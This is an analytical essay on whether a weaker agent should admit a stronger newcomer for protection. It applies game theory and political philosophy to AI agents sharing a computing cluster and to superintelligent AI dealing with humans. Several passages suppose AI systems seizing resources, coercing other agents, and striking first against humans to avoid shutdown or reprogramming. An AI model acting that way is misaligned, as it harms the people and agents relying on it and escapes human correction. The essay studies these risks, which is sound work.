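# Can a weaker agent accept a stronger newcomer in return for protection?

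## What does each side give and get in a protection bargain?

A protection bargain is a deal in which a weaker agent admits a stronger one and gives it something of value in return for a promise of safety. Admission also gives the stronger agent the means to do harm. Small states have made such deals with empires, merchants with princes, and shopkeepers with gangsters. AI systems could make them too, as companies run agents of very unequal ability on the same networks. Economists and political scientists study these bargains as a problem of bargaining and commitment, and philosophers as one of political obligation. Computer scientists took up the subject more recently, while designing software agents that must deal with one another.

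### The parties and the guarantee

The weaker agent, which may be a state, a group of people or an AI system, is already in place and decides whether to admit the newcomer. The newcomer, or entrant, is already more capable or will become so. The outside threat here is a raider that occasionally takes something from the weaker agent. The entrant offers a guarantee of both restraint, which is a promise not to harm the weaker agent itself, and defence, which is a promise to protect the weaker agent from others.

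In an imagined case, the weaker agent is an AI system that has run a firm's computing cluster for some time. It decides which jobs run and holds the credentials. Hostile agents sometimes break in and use up machine time. A newer, more capable agent operated by another company asks for an account with wide permissions and a share of the machines. In return, it offers to leave the older agent's jobs and credentials alone and to keep the intruders out.

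Parts of this are close to what researchers already expect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies may soon deploy agents that use or manage common resources, from web services to roads. It also warns that one AI system could coerce another, such as by hacking it to limit its resources. But restraint has to cover overuse as well as attacks. The paper describes a 2024 experiment in which 15 language models managed simulated fisheries, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced of those models kept the shared resource from collapsing through overuse only 54 percent of the time.

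Defence requires ability as well as good will. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of the promises AI agents make to their users, describes several ways a promise can be empty from the start. The agent may have no tool to perform the promised act, or the act may be up to a third party, whom the agent cannot directly commit. The newcomer on the cluster may have no means of blocking intruders, and it may promise good behaviour on behalf of other agents that its owner runs.

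The weaker agent has to perform first. It admits the stronger one on a single day, when a garrison moves in or an administrator issues the credentials, and the entrant then has to provide protection over all the days that follow. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), used the word "covenant" for a contract in which one party delivers now and trusts the other to deliver later. He wrote that where no common power can compel performance, "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will performe after". He argued that words are too weak to restrain ambition and avarice, so whoever performs first betrays himself to his enemy.

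The weaker agent can spread some of this risk over time. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) uses promise theory, which describes a system through the promises its parts make. In the paper, a promise is a one-sided statement of intent that obliges nobody to reciprocate, and a contract arises when the parties link many promises into conditional loops. A weaker agent can link the fee to the guarantee by paying each period and stopping when the entrant misbehaves. It can seldom make admission conditional in the same way, because an entrant that is already inside may refuse to leave.

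### An example in numbers

Suppose the weaker agent earns 10 in each period, which might be a year for a state or an hour for an AI agent. It loses an average of 4 to the raider, so it keeps 6 if it refuses the entrant. If it accepts, it pays a fee of 1.5, the entrant keeps the raider away, and the weaker agent keeps 8.5. If the entrant breaks the guarantee and turns on the weaker agent, the weaker agent keeps only 2.

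The entrant spends 0.5 per period on defence, so it nets 1. When the guarantee holds, the weaker agent has 2.5 more than it would have alone, and the entrant has 1 more. The total gain of 3.5 is the 4 that the raider no longer takes, minus the 0.5 spent on defence. If the guarantee were certain, any fee between 0.5 and 4 would leave both better off.

But the guarantee is not certain. Let p be the chance that it holds. Accepting then gives the weaker agent, on average,

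8.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6.5p.

Refusing gives 6. Accepting is at least as good as refusing when 2 + 6.5p is at least 6, so p must be at least 4/6.5, or about 0.62.

The sociologist James Coleman argued similarly in 1990 that whether to trust someone depends on the expected gain and the expected loss. In the example, the weaker agent loses 4 (6 less 2) if its trust is misplaced and gains 2.5 (8.5 less 6) if it is well placed, so it needs odds of at least 1.6 to 1 that the entrant is reliable. The rule can mislead if the figures that go into it are wrong. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* shows how network marketing recruiters used stories to make the drawback of selling to friends and family look like a benefit, so that joining seemed rational to the recruit. An entrant much cleverer than the weaker agent can similarly manipulate the weaker agent's estimate of p, or its fear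 of the raider, without changing the payoffs.

The 2 in the example is what the weaker agent has left if the entrant breaks its promise of restraint. If the entrant takes the fee and does no harm but lets the raider through, the weaker agent still has 10 − 1.5 − 4 = 4.5. If that were the worst outcome, a 0.375 chance that the entrant would keep the bargain would be enough to justify accepting. Most of the trust the bargain requires is therefore trust that the entrant will not harm the weaker agent itself. The rule also considers only average outcomes, so a state or firm that could not survive a period at 2 should want a chance well above 0.62.

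So far the guarantee has either held throughout or failed at once, but an entrant may also keep it for years and then break it. The value of that prospect depends on the weaker agent's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next period compared with this one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one period from now and as 8.1 if it comes in two. If a weaker agent with that discount factor knows the guarantee will eventually fail for good, accepting is better only if the guarantee first holds for at least ten periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, two periods are enough. Patience therefore makes the weaker agent warier. It may also make the entrant more reliable, since an entrant that values future fees has more to lose by cheating.

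### When the entrant is also the threat

Suppose instead that the entrant attacks if the weaker agent refuses, leaving the weaker agent with 3 rather than 6. Accepting is then at least as good as refusing when 2 + 6.5p is at least 3, so the threshold falls to 1/6.5, or about 0.15. It falls only because refusing has become worse, since the entrant is no more trustworthy than before and its fee is the same.

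The no-interaction baseline and the disagreement point had the same value in the first version of the example, but now they differ. The no-interaction baseline is what an agent would have if the two had never met, and for the weaker agent it is still 6. The disagreement point is what an agent gets if the two meet and fail to agree, and for the weaker agent it has dropped to 3.

| Weaker agent's position, per period | Entrant goes away if refused | Entrant attacks if refused |
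|---|---|---|
| No-interaction baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Disagreement point | 6 | 3 |
| Accepts, guarantee holds | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Accepts, guarantee broken | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest chance at which accepting pays | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Highest fee worth paying for a certain guarantee | 4 | 7 |

An entrant is selling insurance if it goes away when refused, and practising extortion if it pushes the disagreement point below the baseline, even if the raider is real and the entrant does keep it out. Under extortion, a weaker agent can be right to accept and still be worse off than if it had never met the entrant. If it puts the chance that the guarantee holds at 0.3, accepting is worth 3.95 on average, which is more than the 3 it gets by refusing but well below the baseline of 6. If the entrant can raise its fee, it can use the threat to charge up to 7, which takes everything above the disagreement point.

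The weaker agent may also doubt the threat. If it sees a 50% chance that the entrant would attack, refusal is worth 4.5 and the threshold is about 0.38. A threatening entrant therefore has to make both its threat and its guarantee believable. The more likely the weaker agent thinks an attack is, the less confidence it needs in the guarantee.

The sociologist and historian Charles Tilly built an account of government on this distinction. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) defines a racketeer as someone who "produces both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". A legitimate protector supplies a shield that people need and has little control over whether the danger appears. By that standard, Tilly argued, many governments run protection rackets, because they provoke or invent the foreign threats they defend their citizens against, and because their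 own taxation and repression are often the largest threat those citizens face. The example has so far left out the possibility that the entrant pays the raider. If it does, the weaker agent would have had 10 without either of them, so the true baseline is 10, not 6. The weaker agent therefore needs to know where its raids come from to tell whether it is buying insurance or being extorted.

Tilly took his account of the price of protection from the economic historian Frederic Lane. If a prince can hold off enemies and keep order for 50 units of money but collects 75 in taxes, the remaining 25 is what Lane called tribute. In the running example, the tribute is 1 (the fee of 1.5 less 0.5 for defence). Lane expected a government that its citizens effectively owned to keep tribute low and a self-interested monarch to push it as high as possible. He also thought that competition in violence generally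 raises costs, which favours monopoly, so a weaker agent cannot count on rival protectors to bring the fee down. Tilly said that his essay offered an analogy, with "no evidence worthy of the name". The numbers above also leave out leverage, which is the power to withhold something the entrant needs or to harm it. European populations had leverage in Tilly's account, and their resistance forced would-be rulers to concede protection and limits on their own conduct.

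Hobbes knew the distinction between insurance and extortion but denied that it changed what people owe. He described two ways of acquiring a sovereign. In one, people choose a ruler because they fear one another. In the other, they submit to the man they fear, because he has their lives in his power. Both groups act from fear, he argued, and the sovereign has the same rights over both. He also held that a promise made from fear is binding where no law forbids it, so a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one must keep it unless some new cause of fear arises. People who submit to a conqueror support him with part of their estates, he added, while those who refuse end up supporting him with the whole.

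This bargain includes only the defence part of the guarantee, because the sovereign promises no restraint. No subject can accuse him of injury or punish him, and he cannot forfeit his power. Subjects do keep the right to resist anyone who comes to kill them, which they cannot give up by covenant. Hobbes wrote that "The end of Obedience is Protection", so their obligation lasts only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them, and after that they may look for protection elsewhere.

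Hobbes thought people should accept such terms because almost any government is better than civil war, and all but absolute governments tend to collapse into it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*). In the example, this means that refusal leaves people with 2 or less, so the threshold drops to zero and they should accept a protector however unlikely he is to keep his word. The conclusion depends entirely on that low figure, and anyone who thinks a ruler can do worse than disorder, or that limited governments can last, will reject it. The economic case against Hobbes starts from the part of the guarantee he left out. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that thriving markets need institutions that credibly commit the state to honour rights and that limit its ability to confiscate wealth. If so, the 10 in the example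 will shrink when people expect their protector to take what they produce, because they will produce less.

### What makes a promise credible

Hammond and colleagues define a commitment as an agent binding itself so that going back would be impossible or would leave it much worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe the agent will follow through, and the binding gives them a reason to believe it.

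Without a credible guarantee, both sides can lose. A weaker agent that puts the chance of a kept guarantee at 0.5 will refuse the bargain and stay at 6, although a kept bargain would have given it 8.5 and the entrant 1. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a survey of how AI research could help people and machines cooperate, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out that such failures can occur even when everyone has full information. They illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Talking does not help, but if one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best choice is to cooperate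 as well.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish soft commitment devices, which attach a penalty to breaking a promise, from hard ones, which remove the option of breaking it, as when an invading army burns its boats. They also distinguish unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do. The entrant's promise to defend the weaker agent should be conditional, because the entrant could not collect a fee for defence it would provide anyway. Its promise not to harm the weaker agent should be unconditional, because promising restraint only if it is let in also commits it to attacking if it is refused, which would make the bargain extortion rather than insurance.

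For this reason, a general power to make commitments can both help and harm the weaker agent. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware is more effective when the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. Commitments can also be defensive, as when a state commits never to negotiate with terrorists. An AI agent committed to refusing every demand backed by a threat gives entrants less reason to threaten it, but if one attacks anyway, the agent in the earlier example is left with 3.

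Commitment devices usually need some social or technical support. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation (which an agent can put up as collateral), delegation to a trusted third party, contracts, and hardware. Some recent designs combine several of these. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a client and a provider sign a formal contract, which is enforced by a checkpoint called the Airlock, run by a third party they both trust. The Airlock executes each of the agent's calls only after checking a proof for it. It can also hold a payment until the agent proves that the work is complete, then release it without asking the client again, which prevents the client from withholding the money or the provider from collecting it early. The paper proves that the contract's constraints hold even for a malicious agent, since the check does not depend on how the agent reasons.

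That would deal with the order of moves for anything that passes through the checkpoint. So far the construction covers only one agent under one contract, and it relies on a third party that the entrant cannot overpower. Hobbes raised the same difficulty about sovereigns, arguing that anyone who wants to limit one must submit to a power that can do so, "that is to say, to a greater". On the computing cluster, an entrant that could reach the older agent without passing through the Airlock would need its own reason to keep its word.

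## Can self-interest alone make the stronger agent keep its promise?

An entrant's simplest reason to keep its word would be that doing so earns it more than betrayal. Suppose for now that the balance of power never changes. In the running example, the entrant nets 1 per period while it keeps the guarantee. If it betrays the weaker agent, it can seize 8, leaving the weaker agent with 2. It loses 3 to resistance, so it nets 5 and collects nothing in later periods.

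If d is the entrant's discount factor, an income of 1 per period for ever is worth

1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d).

The entrant does at least as well by keeping the guarantee when 1/(1 − d) is at least 5, that is, when d is at least 0.8. At 0.9 the stream of fees is worth 10, twice the loot, but at 0.5 it is worth only 2, so the entrant attacks on the first day.

The weaker agent can lower this threshold by strengthening its defences or paying a higher fee. Defences that raise the cost of an attack from 3 to 5 reduce the threshold to about 0.67. If the weaker agent pays 2.5 per period, the entrant nets 2 and needs a discount factor of only 0.6. The weaker agent then keeps 7.5 instead of 8.5, still more than the 6 it would have alone. Bargaining the fee down to the entrant's cost of defence would be a mistake, because an entrant that makes no profit has no reason to preserve the arrangement.

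It is easier to get the entrant to defend the weaker agent than to keep it from seizing everything. An entrant that takes the fee and lets the raider through saves only 0.5, and the weaker agent can respond by stopping payment. The entrant would then get 1.5 once instead of 1 per period, which is worthwhile only if its discount factor is below one third. An entrant with a discount factor of 0.5 would therefore defend faithfully if skimping on defence were the only way to cheat, but would seize everything if it could, so years of reliable defence are weak evidence of restraint.

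The discount factor must also include the chance that the entrant will not survive to receive future payoffs. Suppose the entrant on the computing cluster values the next period at 0.9 of this one, but there is a 15 percent chance that its operator will replace it before then. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, and seizing everything becomes the better choice.

### The bandit who stays

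The economist Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why most large societies have had governments. He drew on the case of the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who in 1920s China taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he was robbing them too. Olson's explanation was that a roving bandit takes everything and leaves, while a stationary bandit takes only part, so that his victims go on producing and he can take more later. He also keeps other thieves away, because whatever they take is lost to him. Olson called the ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. On this account, greed can lead a protector both to limit what he takes and to defend his subjects.

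Self-interest also limits both the ruler's restraint and the protection he provides. Olson's ruler raises taxes until a further increase would shrink output so much that he collected less. He pays for order and other public goods only as long as the spending raises his own revenue, so a ruler who takes a third of all income stops when another unit of spending would add less than three units to that income. In the running example, the entrant charges a flat fee of 1.5, which is 15 percent of the weaker agent's 10. If it instead charged 15 percent of whatever the raider left, keeping the raider out would raise its income from 0.9 to 1.5. That gain of 0.6 would justify defending the weaker agent at a cost of 0.5, but if defence cost 0.7, the entrant would let the raider take 4.

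Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, as opposed to a wolf that preys on elk. The comparison is apt, but it also implies that the protection is conditional, because a rancher looks after a herd for what it yields and stops protecting an animal that is worth more dead.

The ruler's time horizon matters as much as his greed. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. If he has no future to consider, he is a roving bandit again. A ruler who takes a long view has good reason to promise never to confiscate, since people who believe him will invest more. But no court can hold him to that promise, and his subjects can foresee that he might stop thinking long-term if his throne became insecure or he had no heir. Olson therefore concluded that an autocrat's promises are "never completely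 credible". Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had all respected their subjects' property and contracts.

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of this argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and names Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who do not fit. The objection is serious because both men held power for decades, so a short horizon does not explain their famines and purges. Olson did allow that autocrats want revenue largely for military power, prestige and bigger domains. But his ruler still protects the source of that revenue, and a ruler who cares more about remaking or terrorising his subjects than taxing them may not. A weaker agent therefore has to know what an entrant wants before relying on its self-interest.

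### Sanctions, exit and captivity

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applied the same logic to an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans. The model's ASI gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make paperclips, which require zinc that humans own. Humans are the weaker party throughout, and the model concerns only the ASI's restraint towards them, since it does not offer to defend them against anyone. Thompson removes the humans' protections one at a time.

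At first, humans can still punish theft. The ASI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and humans then decide whether to impose a sanction, such as a fine, a cap on its electricity or the loss of its internet access. A sanction would leave the ASI worse off than if it had paid, so however impatient it is, it trades if it expects humans to carry out the threat. They will do so only if punishing the ASI harms them less than the theft does. Thompson accepts that people may rationally tolerate some harms for this reason, as societies tolerate some crime. An ASI that understood this could steal a little at a time and never give humans enough reason to punish it.

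Next, the ASI becomes too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas and humans can move part of their production there. The ASI can steal everything now, after which they leave for good, or it can skim a moderate share each period and keep them. Let S be what it gets from stealing in the first period, s what it can still get in each period after that, and T what it gets per period by skimming. It holds back when

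d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the ASI gains today by stealing, and the left-hand side is the discounted value of what it loses later. With the running example's figures (S = 5, T = 1, s = 0), the condition becomes 5d ≥ 4, so the threshold for the discount factor is 0.8, as before. If the ASI could go on extracting 0.5 per period after breaking its promise, the threshold would rise to about 0.89. If it could extract 1, no degree of patience would be enough. Self-interest can therefore give the ASI a reason to keep its promise only if breaking it causes a lasting loss.

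Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which protectors compete by taking less. The threat to leave is credible because the model assumes that a rival will take less than the local ASI, for instance because it needs less zinc. The model also assumes that people can move what they produce, that the rivals do not collude, and that each ASI has a secure monopoly on theft in its own area. If rivals could conquer one another's areas, competition could make them more dangerous to the people they protect. Each would have reason to doubt that it would collect next year's share, and so would have reason to take as much as it could now, as Olson's ruler does when he expects to lose power soon.

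If humans cannot leave, or the ASIs collude, the humans face a monopolist. The ASI then chooses between stealing and taxing, and the condition for taxing is the same inequality, but the later loss now comes from lower production instead of people leaving. After a total confiscation, people have little reason to produce, so there is less to take. Thompson argues that an ASI would probably satisfy this inequality because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up, so most of its existence lies in the future. That is plausible for an ASI that nobody can switch off, but much less so for an agent on a firm's cluster, which may be replaced within months even though it could in principle run forever.

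Thompson also accepts that this case covers slavery. The monopolist would be a "rational slave-owner", providing food, health care and education to the extent that they increased what it could extract. The argument rules out cruelty that wastes output, but it does not protect people who cost more to keep than they produce, or require the owner to leave anyone more than they need to keep working.

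### Payment in advance

Finally, the ASI gets only one chance to take anything and has no stake in what happens afterwards. Thompson borrowed the solution from Leeson's (2007) study of caravan traders in west central Africa. *Trading with Bandits* draws on the reports of about 20 European travellers from the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans, usually of 70 or 80 people, went inland to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from villages. They controlled the supply of firearms and could retreat towards the coast with whatever they took, so robbery was often cheaper for them than trade.

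Economists usually say that people deal honestly without courts because cheats face a boycott, in which others refuse to trade with them. Leeson points out that a boycott works when the stronger party stays put and the weaker one can move, as when medieval merchants stopped visiting a ruler's city. In Africa only the stronger party was mobile, so villagers could refuse to deal with a violent caravan again but could not stop it from coming back.

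The villagers could, however, control how much they produced. A village that kept only a little more than it needed to live on was hardly worth raiding. Villages therefore sold on credit, producing the goods after the caravan had paid. They also demanded payments from visiting traders to cover the risk of dealing with them. Leeson calls these payments tribute, though here the strong paid the weak, the reverse of the tribute Lane described. He presents these practices as a cheaper way for the strong to commit themselves than Olson's remedy, in which the bandit sets up a government over his victims.

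In Thompson's version, humans produce only enough zinc for themselves until the ASI pays. Let E be the ASI's gain from trade and I be its gain from ignoring humans and doing something else. The ASI pays one step before it receives the zinc, so it pays only if its discount factor d is at least I/E. If trade were worth 4 to it and its best alternative were worth 3, it would need a discount factor of at least 0.75. Below that, it leaves humans alone. Once paid, humans deliver, because the ASI would otherwise take what little they have.

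| Humans' position | What restrains the ASI | Patience it needs | What humans get when restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Sanctions that cost humans less than the theft | None | The market price |
| They cannot punish, but can leave | Loss of their output to a rival | d(S − s) ≥ S − T | Their output, less what the ASI skims |
| They cannot leave | Loss of future output | d(S − s) ≥ S − T | Their output, less tax |
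| The ASI has only one chance to take | No surplus to steal before it pays | d ≥ I/E | The market price, paid in advance |

Thompson says that human welfare falls at every step. It clearly falls when sanctions disappear, because humans go from selling their zinc to losing part of it every period. A monopolist is also clearly more dangerous than a protector with rivals. If an impatient ASI steals everything, people who can leave suffer the full loss once and then a smaller one under someone else, while captives suffer the full loss every period. It is less clear that welfare falls at the last step. By the model's own payoffs, people who insist on payment in advance either trade on full terms or live undisturbed at subsistence, and both are better than being taxed. But the danger they must plan around has become worse, since they will lose any surplus they let the ASI see.

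Withholding output also protects only what the weaker agent has yet to produce. The caravans in Leeson's study dealt in slaves as well as ivory, and a village could not protect its people by producing less. Similarly, the older agent on the cluster can decline to schedule tomorrow's jobs, but the entrant can take the machines without its help.

### Reputation and the choice of partners

A boycott hurts an entrant that has other business to lose. Suppose it guards five agents on the terms of the running example, and all five dismiss it if it betrays one. By betraying one, it gains 5 but loses an income of 5 per period, so it keeps its word however impatient it is. But if it can betray all five on the same day, it gains 25 and the patience threshold returns to 0.8. Coordinated copies of a single AI model, running on many clusters, could do this more easily than a king with five provinces. Reputation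 also restrains the entrant only if victims can tell others what happened and those others have something the entrant still wants.

*Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulated what happens when agents of unequal strength can choose whom to deal with. Agents met in pairs and either fought for a resource or yielded. An agent that yielded to a fighter got 0.4, and two that yielded got 0.6 each. When both fought, the fight lowered their payoffs, but the higher-ranked agent received a bonus that the researchers varied between 0 and 1. In the main runs, 20 agents learned by trial and error how to behave as visitors and as hosts. When they were equal in power, they settled on a convention that avoided fights, such as the host always yielding to the visitor.

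When the simulation paired agents at random, the strongest stopped following the convention once the bonus reached 0.4, the payoff for yielding to a fighter. Near 0.7 the convention collapsed, with the top half of the population always fighting and the bottom half always yielding. When agents could choose whom to visit, the convention survived at every level of the bonus. The others stopped visiting the bullies, who never made up more than about a fifth of the population. In a further version, rank depended on past winnings. Bullies whom everyone avoided became poorer, lost rank and went back to cooperating, and over time all the agents earned the same.

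No agent had to organise a coalition for this to happen, which is encouraging for weak agents that cannot coordinate. But the agents in the simulation chose only whom to visit, and none of them could turn a visitor away. The strongest bully kept visiting the others, and they kept yielding to it. They could tolerate this because yielding still earned them 0.4. A weaker agent that stands to lose 8 out of 10 is in a different position, and its main decision is whether to admit the newcomer at all. Foley and colleagues also note that their result assumes bullies cannot change the game itself. A newcomer with wide permissions on a cluster might be able to cut the older agent off from every other partner.

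### Trade between humans and AI systems

If an entrant keeps its promise only while it benefits from doing so, one remedy is to increase the benefit. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose doing this by law. In their model, humans are the incumbents and the newcomers are AI systems with roughly human ability and their own goals. Under current law, these systems are property. Their owners will want to shut down or reprogram any system whose goals conflict with the owners' goals, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack first.

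Each side can attack the other or ignore it. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both attack.

Salib and Goldstein think a bare promise of restraint, such as a right for AIs not to be shut down arbitrarily, would not help. Such a right is a transfer from humans to AIs, so the more generous it is, the more humans gain by withdrawing it later, and the AIs know this. In some versions of the game, no transfer is both large enough for the AIs and small enough for humans. The AIs need at least 1,000 to be better off complying than fighting, and humans need to keep at least 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. If a side that attacks an unresisting opponent gains only 3,999, the two conditions cannot both be met, because together they require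 4,000.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a seller who values some goods at 1 and a buyer who values them at 6 and would pay 3. Without courts, this too is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the sale never happens. If either can sue, both keep the contract and both gain. Courts could not enforce a contract not to attack, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue. But they can enforce many small contracts, such as one in which humans supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. The AIs would also need rights to hold property and to sue for wrongs done to them, or they could not keep what they earned. As the gains mount up, each side has more to lose by ending the relationship, so self-interest would keep both from attacking.

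Their figures give a rough idea of how much trade this would take. Suppose peace is worth 3,000, as before, and trade adds g in every period. Peace is then at least as good as a successful surprise attack when 3,000 + g/(1 − d) is at least 5,000, where d is the discount factor. If d is 0.9, g has to be at least 200, and if d is 0.5, g has to be at least 1,000. Some danger remains even then, because a side that expects an attack anyway still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring the threat. Each side must therefore also believe that the other values the trade enough to hold back.

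Salib and Goldstein limit the argument to AIs of "moderate power", which might win a war with humanity but would run a real risk in fighting one. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might face no such risk and need nothing humans could sell. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile for longer than many people assume, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than humans at everything might pay them to do some tasks if its time was worth more elsewhere. Thompson relies on the same point, imagining an ASI that leaves zinc to humans so that it can work on interstellar engineering.

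The argument fails if the AI can build machines that do those tasks with fewer resources than dealing with people takes, which becomes more likely as its abilities grow. Thompson suggests that humans could still pay a self-sufficient ASI to limit the harm it does them, and would offer more to limit greater harm. But the payment must be something the ASI wants. Once the ASI can get as much without humans as it gets by taxing them, s is as large as T in the formula above, and even a perfectly patient ASI gains nothing by holding back.

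## What happens when the stronger agent grows faster than the weaker one?

In the running example, self-interest could keep the entrant honest because its strength never changed. Suppose instead that resistance costs the entrant 3 if it attacks in period 0, and half as much in each later period. If it breaks the guarantee in period t, it nets

8 − 3(1/2)^t,

which is 5 in period 0, 6.5 in period 1 and nearly 8 after a while. Let both agents have a discount factor of 0.85. An entrant that never grew would keep its word, because fees of 1 per period are worth about 6.67 in total and an attack is worth only 5. A growing entrant also has to choose when to attack. Each period, it can attack at once or collect one more fee and attack in the next.

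| Period | Value of attacking now | Value of one more fee, then attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 6.53 |
| 1 | 6.50 | 7.16 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 7.48 |
| 3 | 7.63 | 7.64 |
| 4 | 7.81 | 7.72 |

The entrant keeps its promise in periods 0 to 3 and breaks it in period 4. By period 2 an attack is already worth more than all future fees, but resistance is still falling fast enough that the entrant gains by waiting. By period 4 the entrant would lose less than 0.2 to resistance, so waiting longer would reduce that loss too little to be worthwhile.

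A weaker agent that foresees this expects 8.5 in each of the first four periods and 2 in every later period, worth about 34 in total. Refusing is worth 40, so the weaker agent refuses, even though a lasting guarantee would be worth 56.7. The entrant gets nothing, but it would have earned 6.67 if it could have committed to keeping the bargain.

In the example, the weaker agent could not have learned from four periods of faithful service what the entrant would do in the fifth. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in the standard models of war a rising state has a vested interest in peace, because peace lets its power grow. They object that some weak but rising states have gone to war anyway, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War, and that earlier theories take growth as given. The entrant waits to attack only because nobody interferes with its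 growth. If it expected the weaker agent to cut off its resources in period 2, it would attack in period 1.

The weaker agent could rescue this bargain by paying 1.7 instead of 1.5. The entrant would then net 1.2 per period, worth 8 in total, and an attack never yields quite that much. But the fee would have to rise again if anything made an attack more profitable. The entrant, not the weaker agent, may also be setting the fee. Under the original terms, it can credibly threaten from period 2 onwards to attack unless the weaker agent pays more. A weaker agent that expects to keep 2 after an attack would give in to any demand that left it slightly more than 2, so it could lose almost everything without being attacked.

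### Why a rising power cannot buy peace

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why states fight even when both would prefer a settlement. In its model, a rising state makes a demand in each period, and a declining state either gives in or goes to war.

Suppose a rising state and a declining state are dividing a territory that yields 1 per period, and their discount factor is 0.9, so the whole territory is worth 10. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.3 today and 0.8 from the next period on, and each side loses 1 by fighting. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, the rising state will demand 0.9 of the territory, the most the declining state would give up without a fight. Even if the rising state hands over the whole territory today, the declining state gets 1 now and 0.1 in each later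 period, worth 1.9 in total, so it attacks. Both would do better with a permanent division that gave the declining state 0.65 of the territory. The declining state's share would be worth 6.5, and the rising state's would be worth 3.5, compared with the 2 it can expect from war.

In general, if d is the discount factor, p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift, and c is the declining state's cost of war, the declining state attacks when

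d·p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)².

Neither side in this model is mistaken about the other or wants war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it fears that its rival will attack later. In a protection bargain, the weaker agent's equivalent of attacking early is refusing to admit the newcomer while it still can.

Fearon also considers concessions that themselves shift power, such as strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. Both sides had wished to avoid the war that followed. Admitting a stronger newcomer is a concession of this kind, because it puts the newcomer in a better position to demand further concessions.

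Admitting the newcomer in small steps may help. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) discusses a later model by Fearon in which one state demands territory a little at a time. If each gain adds only a little to its strength, the other state never fights. Powell shows that if war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a single concession would have to raise the taker's chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Small steps prevent the fighting, but the conceding state keeps losing territory, and each demand leaves it indifferent between giving in and going to war.

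Powell's main result is a condition that covers all these cases. Let B be the total value of what the two sides are dividing, now and in the future. Let R₀ be what the rising side could secure by force now, R₁ what it could secure in the next period, and D what the declining side could secure now. To keep the peace, the rising side must offer the declining side at least D. It can give up everything in the current period, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less than R₁ afterwards, because it will be able to take that much by force. Every peaceful bargain therefore fails when

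dR₁ − R₀ > B − (R₀ + D).

The left-hand side measures how much power shifts in one period. The right-hand side is the surplus from agreement, which is what the two agents would waste if they used force.

In the running example, keeping the bargain yields 9.5 per period after the cost of defence, so B is 63.3. The weaker agent can secure 40 by refusing, and the entrant can secure nothing while outside, so the surplus is 23.3. Admission lets the entrant take at most 8, or 6.8 after discounting. That is well below the surplus, so a workable bargain exists, and the fee of 1.7 is one way to reach it. If the entrant could also take 3.5 in every period after the attack, R₁ would be 27.8, or 23.7 after discounting. That is more than the surplus, so no schedule of payments out of their joint income could make the bargain work.

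Better information would not remove the problem. A weaker agent that learned exactly how fast the entrant would grow might refuse a bargain it would otherwise have accepted. Similarly, Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted, so the outbreak of the Second World War fits badly with most formal theories of war, in which uncertainty is the cause and states would settle if they knew each other's strength and resolve.

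Historical evidence suggests that shifting power contributes to wars more often than it causes them alone. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from growing stronger. But Fearon doubts that this motive alone produced the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growth and ran a serious risk of war because of it, yet at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped Russia would back down.

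### Slow growth and limits on growth

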